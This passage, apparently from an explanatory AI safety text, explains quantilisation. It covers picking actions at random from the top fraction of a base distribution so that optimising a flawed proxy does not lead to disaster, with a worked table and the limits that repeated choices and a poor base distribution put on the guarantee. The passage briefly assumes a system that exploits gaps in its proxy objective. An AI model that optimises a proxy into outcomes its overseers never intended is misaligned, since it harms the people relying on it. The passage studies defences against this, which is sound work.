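| 50% | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
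| 10% | 1% | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.00 | −9.10 |
| 0.1% (the top reply only) | 100% | none chosen | −100 |

A smaller fraction gives better ordinary replies but a higher chance of disaster. Here the best fraction is a little under 50%, which gives up about a quarter of the value available from perfectly optimising the ordinary replies. If the disaster had a value of −1 instead, a much smaller fraction would be best. Choosing the fraction well requires some idea of how bad the overlooked cases are, but not of which cases they are.

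Quantilising can also help when the proxy omits an attribute. In the quarter circle, the point that maximises b has 45% of the best value. A random point from the tenth with the highest b averages 60%, and a random point from the whole quarter circle averages 57%.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If careful clerks often make a certain mistake, a quantiliser can make it even more often. It is also unlikely to select excellent actions that people almost never take. With q at 10%, an action that a clerk would choose once in a million times has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of being selected.

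Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row and the system quantilises each one separately with q at 10%, the disaster can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising whole plans instead keeps the limit at ten times. But this requires a base distribution over whole plans, and developers need good reason to believe that a typical plan from it is safe.
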